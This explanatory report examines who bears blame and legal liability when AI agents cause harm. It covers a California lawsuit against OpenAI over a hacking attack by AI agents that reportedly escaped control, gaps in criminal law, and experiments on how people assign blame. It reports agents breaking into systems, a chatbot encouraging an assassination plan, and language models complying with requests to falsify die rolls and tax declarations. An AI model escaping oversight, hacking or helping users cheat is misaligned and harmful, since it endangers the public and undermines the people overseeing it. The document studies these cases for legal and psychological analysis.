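California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, in an environment with known flaws and without proper oversight, and that it missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. This wording matters because, if AB 316 applies, OpenAI cannot blame the agents' autonomy but can still argue that it could not have foreseen the attack.

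The state relies on two laws. The first prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state says that OpenAI misled the public about its safety measures. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint says that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed 27. The second concerns public nuisances, which interfere with rights that a community shares. The state will have to show that careless AI testing endangers the public, because an attack on one company might look like a private wrong.

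Under these routes, the state doesn't have to prove that a particular customer lost money, but the penalties depend on how the court counts violations. The maximum is 2,500 dollars per violation for each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its company. If the court counted 80 losses of control, the total would be 400,000 dollars, which is trivial for OpenAI. In an earlier case about pelvic implants, California's courts counted misleading marketing communications instead and ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay about 302 million dollars. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. It is also seeking a court order to change how OpenAI works, which could matter more than the penalties.

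*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. OpenAI also says it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. The fact that other laboratories have identified the same problem is a weak defence to a charge of misleading the public, and may even support the claim that the danger was foreseeable.

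### Crimes that no person intended

Most serious crimes require a guilty mind as well as a guilty act. When someone gets a child or an unwitting courier to commit a crime, the law treats him as having committed it himself. A person who tells an AI agent to commit a crime is therefore just as liable. Liability is harder to assign when the user asked for something legal and the agent chose a criminal way to do it. The agent has no guilty mind in law, and the user, the developer and anyone the agent hired may all have lacked one too.

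Krook compares such an agent to an "accessory", a person who helps or encourages somebody else's crime. In English law, a few approving words can make someone an accessory if they mean to encourage the crime. In 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail with a crossbow at Windsor Castle. He had told a chatbot on the Replika app that he intended to kill the Queen, and it had replied "That's very wise". A human friend who wrote that might have been guilty as an accessory. Chail went to prison, but there was nobody to convict for encouraging him.

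American hacking law has the same weakness. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. Zweifel-Keegan reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor, told a Senate hearing in autumn 2026 that such laws are poorly equipped for agents. Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, notes that the law would be clear if a person, rather than OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, had carried out the break-ins.

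The Act still works when a company knows what its agent is doing. Perplexity's shopping agent logged into Amazon accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. PYMNTS reports that a federal court ordered a temporary halt in March 2026 because the customers' permission was not enough. The dispute then went to an appeals court.

Prosecutors could rely more on recklessness, which usually means consciously taking an unjustified risk. An operator who had watched an agent break into one system and then gave it access to others might be reckless, but somebody who never thought about the danger would not be. Krook therefore proposes strict liability for users and for the people whom agents hire, where the risk is common knowledge, and for developers where the harm is to the public. It would be harsh to convict a courier who did not know that his errand was part of a crime, and the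 "common knowledge" test may not protect him reliably. The compromise in Britain's food safety law seems fairer, since it would let a defendant avoid conviction by proving that she took all reasonable precautions.

In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise a vehicle to drive itself only if a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", takes responsibility for how it drives. While the system is driving, the person in the driver's seat is immune from prosecution for offences such as speeding or dangerous driving. She must still take over when the car gives a valid signal to do so, and she remains responsible for matters such as insurance and seat belts. The company can be fined or lose its authorisation, and it commits a crime if it gives the regulator false safety information or withholds it. Under a 2018 law, the victim of a crash can claim from the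 car's insurer, which may then recover the money from the manufacturer. The government aims to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027.

The immunity would not have protected Rafaela Vasquez in Tempe, because Uber's test car needed a person to watch the road constantly, and the Act allows authorisation only for cars that can drive without constant monitoring. The Act also depends on a regulator approving each type of car before the public can use it. An agent like MJ Rathbun needs no such approval before release, so there is no equivalent step at which the law could require a company to accept responsibility for it.

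## How people misjudge blame when an AI system is involved

To study how people assign blame when an AI system contributes to harm, psychologists give them short invented cases and ask them to rate how much each party is to blame, usually from 0 to 100. There is no agreed correct rating, so a high score alone doesn't show that anyone has made a mistake. Changing one detail of a case reveals more. People are probably misjudging if their ratings change with a detail that shouldn't matter, or stay the same when an important detail changes.

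### When a driver and an automated car both make mistakes

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues described cars with a main driver and a second driver who could step in. Either driver could be a person or a machine. In some stories, only the second driver made a mistake, swerving into a pedestrian whom the car would otherwise have missed. In others, the main driver kept going towards the pedestrian and the second driver did not step in.

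When two drivers shared a car and only one erred, participants mostly blamed that driver, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine both erred, participants in the first study, which had 786 people, rated the human about 17 points higher for blame and causal responsibility. For the same mistake, a machine acting as main driver was rated 68 when the second driver was another machine but 57 when the second driver was human.

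When Awad and colleagues presented the cases as realistic newspaper articles, the gap was about 11 points among 375 people, but under 3 among 2,000 people chosen to represent the US population. They worry that juries will let carmakers off too lightly, but a gap of under 3 points supports that worry much less than the 17-point gap does.

Later work also finds that people blame the human supervisor, and suggests that they make little allowance for what she could do. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (2022), Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues gave each of 250 people one of five stories in which a car suddenly asks its driver to take over, and she fails. The driver was either paying attention, distracted by the car's entertainment system, or daydreaming. Participants recognised that a distracted driver was less aware of the road and less able to avoid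 the crash, but their ratings of her ability had no detectable effect on how responsible they held her. Overall, they rated the driver's responsibility about 65 points above the car's and 56 points above the manufacturer's.

Some of this is defensible, because a driver who reads the news at the wheel has made herself less able to react, but that doesn't explain why participants held a daydreaming driver about equally responsible. With only 50 people per story, though, the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

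### When the machine drives alone

The result reverses when there is no human in the car to blame. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) reports two studies, with 198 and 317 participants, in which people judged a human or a machine that was driving alone and made the same mistake. They blamed the machine somewhat more. High expectations of the machine do not seem to be the reason, because participants in the larger study already thought it was more likely to make a mistake.

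Other experiments on cars had similar results. *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* found that people blamed the automated car more in five of six scenarios, and *Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?* found the same for accidents described without details. But *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found that blame depended on who had broken a norm, whether that was a person or a machine.

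| Study | Participants | Comparison | Who got more blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awad and colleagues | 786 in the first study, 2,000 in the last | Human and machine share a car and both err | Human |
| Beckers and colleagues | 250 | Human fails to take over from the car | Human |
| Franklin and colleagues | 198, then 317 | Human or machine drives alone and errs | Machine |
| *Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?* | 2,647 | Human-driven or automated car has an accident with no details given | Machine |
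| Meier and colleagues | Three studies | Human or machine breaks a norm | Neither |

Much of the conflict may come from whether participants had somebody else to blame. Meier and colleagues also found that blaming one party more led people to blame the other less. *The Double Standard of Ownership*, which compares blame for owners with blame for property that can act by itself, notes that asking about both at once might encourage this trade-off. Since two parties can each be fully to blame, it is safer to judge each one separately before comparing them.

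### Cheating through a machine

People who give instructions to AI systems can also misjudge their own part. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, using a task that gives people a small reason to lie. Participants watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and earned one cent for each point reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents and a report of ten sixes earned 60.

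In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple program do it. In the second, 801 people took part and those offered the program could choose whether to use it. About half did, and their results were almost the same as in the first study:

| Method | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting in person | Entered each number | About 95% |
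| Rules | Stated what the program should report for each face of the die | About 75% |
| Example data | Chose one of three sets of past reports to train the program | About 50% |
| Goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

This is probably because people want the money but also want to think of themselves as honest. A participant who writes the rule "if the die shows 1, report 6" has spelled out a lie, while one who turns a dial towards profit can tell herself that she only asked for a good result and left the method to the program. But false reports were the only way to earn more in this task, so asking for profit meant asking for false reports. Köbis and colleagues also asked participants about guilt and other moral emotions, but found no clear pattern. Their results show that people cheated more when they could leave the method unstated, but only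 suggest that it felt less like cheating.

The 15% figure should also be read with care, because the dial had seven settings and only the most accurate one counted as honest. A participant who set it at random would have counted as a cheat six times out of seven. However, participants who entered the numbers themselves had many more ways to cheat, and very few did. The main results also held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead of classifying people as honest or dishonest.

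### How AI systems and people respond to dishonest requests

Most people now instruct AI systems in ordinary language, which can be as explicit as a rule or as vague as a dial. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions for both a human and a chatbot to report the rolls. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, judging by the reports their writers said they expected. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes one participant who hinted at it by writing "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". The study found no clear sign that people asked the chatbot to cheat more often than they asked the human.

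The language models obeyed more often than people did. Köbis and colleagues recruited 975 people to carry out the instructions, paying them more if they reported what the writer wanted, and gave the same instructions to language models. When the writer wanted a six every time, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied in 98% of cases and Llama 3.3 in 79%. Many of the people refused and reported honestly, although it cost them money.

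A fourth study replaced the die task with a tax task. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, and 35% of the declared amount went to the Red Cross. The models complied with about 60% of requests to declare nothing. Across the two tasks, people complied with only about 25% to 40% of requests for full cheating. In the tax task, participants did intend slightly more cheating when they instructed a machine. On average, they wanted a machine to declare 82.9% of their income and a human to declare 85.0%.

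Reminding the models about honesty often failed to stop them. The most effective measure was an explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's instruction, which a user who wants to cheat is unlikely to add. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so their compliance rates are weak evidence about current systems. The findings about dials and example data don't have this problem, because they concern what people asked simple programs to do.

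When an employer hints that he wants something dishonest done, an employee may ask what he means or refuse. An AI system that just complies removes that check, so the wording of the instruction matters more when we judge the person who gave it.

### How observers judge a vague instruction

Observers also blame people less for vague instructions. In Carro and Lagnado (2026), *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, about 160 people read one of three stories in which an AI system hacked into bank accounts. The user had told it to make money by hacking, had told it only to make money, or had set neither the goal nor the method:

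| What the user specified | Average blame for the user | Average blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The goal and the method | 87 | 47 |
| Only the goal | 50 | 74 |
| Neither | 49 | 73 |

A user who set only the goal got almost the same blame as one who set nothing. This may be reasonable in this case, because there are many honest ways to make money. The die-roll task had none, so a participant who asked for profit there deserves much less benefit of the doubt.

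When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and the human did the hacking, participants considered the human the greater cause, so the results do not mean that people always prefer to blame the machine. Adding a developer to the story reduced the causal role participants assigned to the user but not the one they assigned to the AI.

*AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, a randomised experiment about a legal decision, found a similar shift. In it, 300 people read about an AI system with a small, moderate or large role. The average responsibility they assigned to the human fell from 5.6 on a seven-point scale when the AI's role was smallest to 3.9 when it was largest, while the AI's rose from 2.0 to 4.8. But the stories also varied how much authority the human had, so part of this shift is justified.

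### Describing an AI system as humanlike

Companies often write that an AI system "understands" or "decides". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that such language can shift blame away from the people behind the system, but acknowledges that controlled research is still needed. Experiments so far have produced conflicting results.

Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, had 122 American students read about "Dr. A.I.", a chatbot whose dangerous cold remedy put people in hospital. One version described the chatbot as an agent that "tried" to give good advice, and the other described it as a tool that a company had designed. In their statistical model, the agent version led students to assign less responsibility to the company. It also led students with little experience of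 AI to assign more responsibility to the chatbot.

The plain averages do not show this. The company scored 72 in the agent version and 69 in the tool version, the opposite of the predicted direction, and the chatbot scored about 50 in both. The agent version also said that the chatbot "made an error", while the tool version mentioned no error, so even if there was an effect, the humanlike wording may not have caused it.

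*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, in which 718 people read several pages that described AI in either humanlike or neutral terms. Before and after reading, they ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system by responsibility for various harms, such as a chatbot giving a restaurant's customer the wrong opening hours. The language made little or no difference to their rankings.

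This evidence is better, but not conclusive. To check that reading could change opinions, Hou and colleagues gave another 97 people articles about the dangers of AI. These readers became more pessimistic about AI's effect on society and about safety testing, but the results favoured no change in how they ranked users and developers. The rankings may be hard to shift in one sitting. Participants also read general articles and then judged unrelated cases, whereas the students read humanlike wording about the incident itself.

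There is no good evidence yet that humanlike words alone protect companies from blame. There is stronger evidence that people shift blame when the AI system makes more of the decisions in a story. Anyone reading a company's account of an incident should first check what the company claims the system did, and only then whether it used humanlike words.

### Blaming something that cannot be punished

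People sometimes blame an AI system even though they don't think it can feel anything. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors and divide fault among a victim, a deployer, a user and an AI system. Among those who passed a comprehension check, 36% gave the AI system some fault in at least one of their two cases. Yet two-thirds of participants gave the AI systems they used in daily life a rating of zero for the ability to feel pain and pleasure, and these ratings barely predicted how much they blamed the AI.

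In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2021), Gabriel Lima and colleagues found that people wanted to punish AI systems and robots, but did not believe punishment would deter wrongdoing or give the systems what they deserved. People were also unwilling to let the systems own assets, which would make it impossible to fine them. These views may be less contradictory than they look. Awad and colleagues point out that we can blame a forest fire for driving people from their homes without wanting to punish it.

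Blaming the AI becomes a practical problem when somebody else has to take over its share. Nguyen and colleagues told their jurors that an AI system cannot legally be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. One juror's answers changed as follows:

| Party | With the AI system | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | 10% | 25% |
| Deployer | 40% | 30% |
| User | 35% | 45% |
| AI system | 15% | – |

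The victim's share of the fault more than doubled, although she had done nothing different. If she had lost 100,000 dollars and the law reduced her compensation by her share of the fault, this would cost her 15,000 dollars.

Jurors moved some of the AI's share of the blame to the victim or user in 71 of 97 judgments, which is a mistake if the deployer should take all of that share. If everyone else's share should instead grow in proportion, jurors gave the victim or user too much in 26 of 95 judgments. The lower figure is better evidence of a mistake, because a juror who scales up the remaining shares in proportion hasn't singled anyone out for extra blame.

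### Checking a judgment

Anyone who blames the person nearest to the harm should ask what that person could have done in the time available. Participants in Beckers and colleagues' experiment recognised that a distracted driver was less able to act, but did not take this into account when assigning responsibility. This is how a supervisor can become a "moral crumple zone", as Rafaela Vasquez partly did after the Tempe crash. The term describes a person who is blamed for the behaviour of an automated system they had limited control over.

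Stopping an inquiry at "the AI decided" is another warning sign. One of Nguyen and colleagues' jurors gave an AI system 65% of the fault for deleting a business's data, and saw no reason to blame the deployer separately because the deployer "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". The researchers had written the case so that the deployer contributed to the harm. It helps to restate the event with people as the subjects, by asking who gave the system access to the data and who let it delete files without asking for permission.

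Before excusing someone for giving a vague instruction, we should ask whether it could have been carried out honestly. If it couldn't, as with the dial in the die-roll task, the instruction was a request to cheat. An instruction to keep the coffee-machine shop's customers satisfied could be carried out honestly in several ways, so we need to know what the person who gave it could have foreseen.
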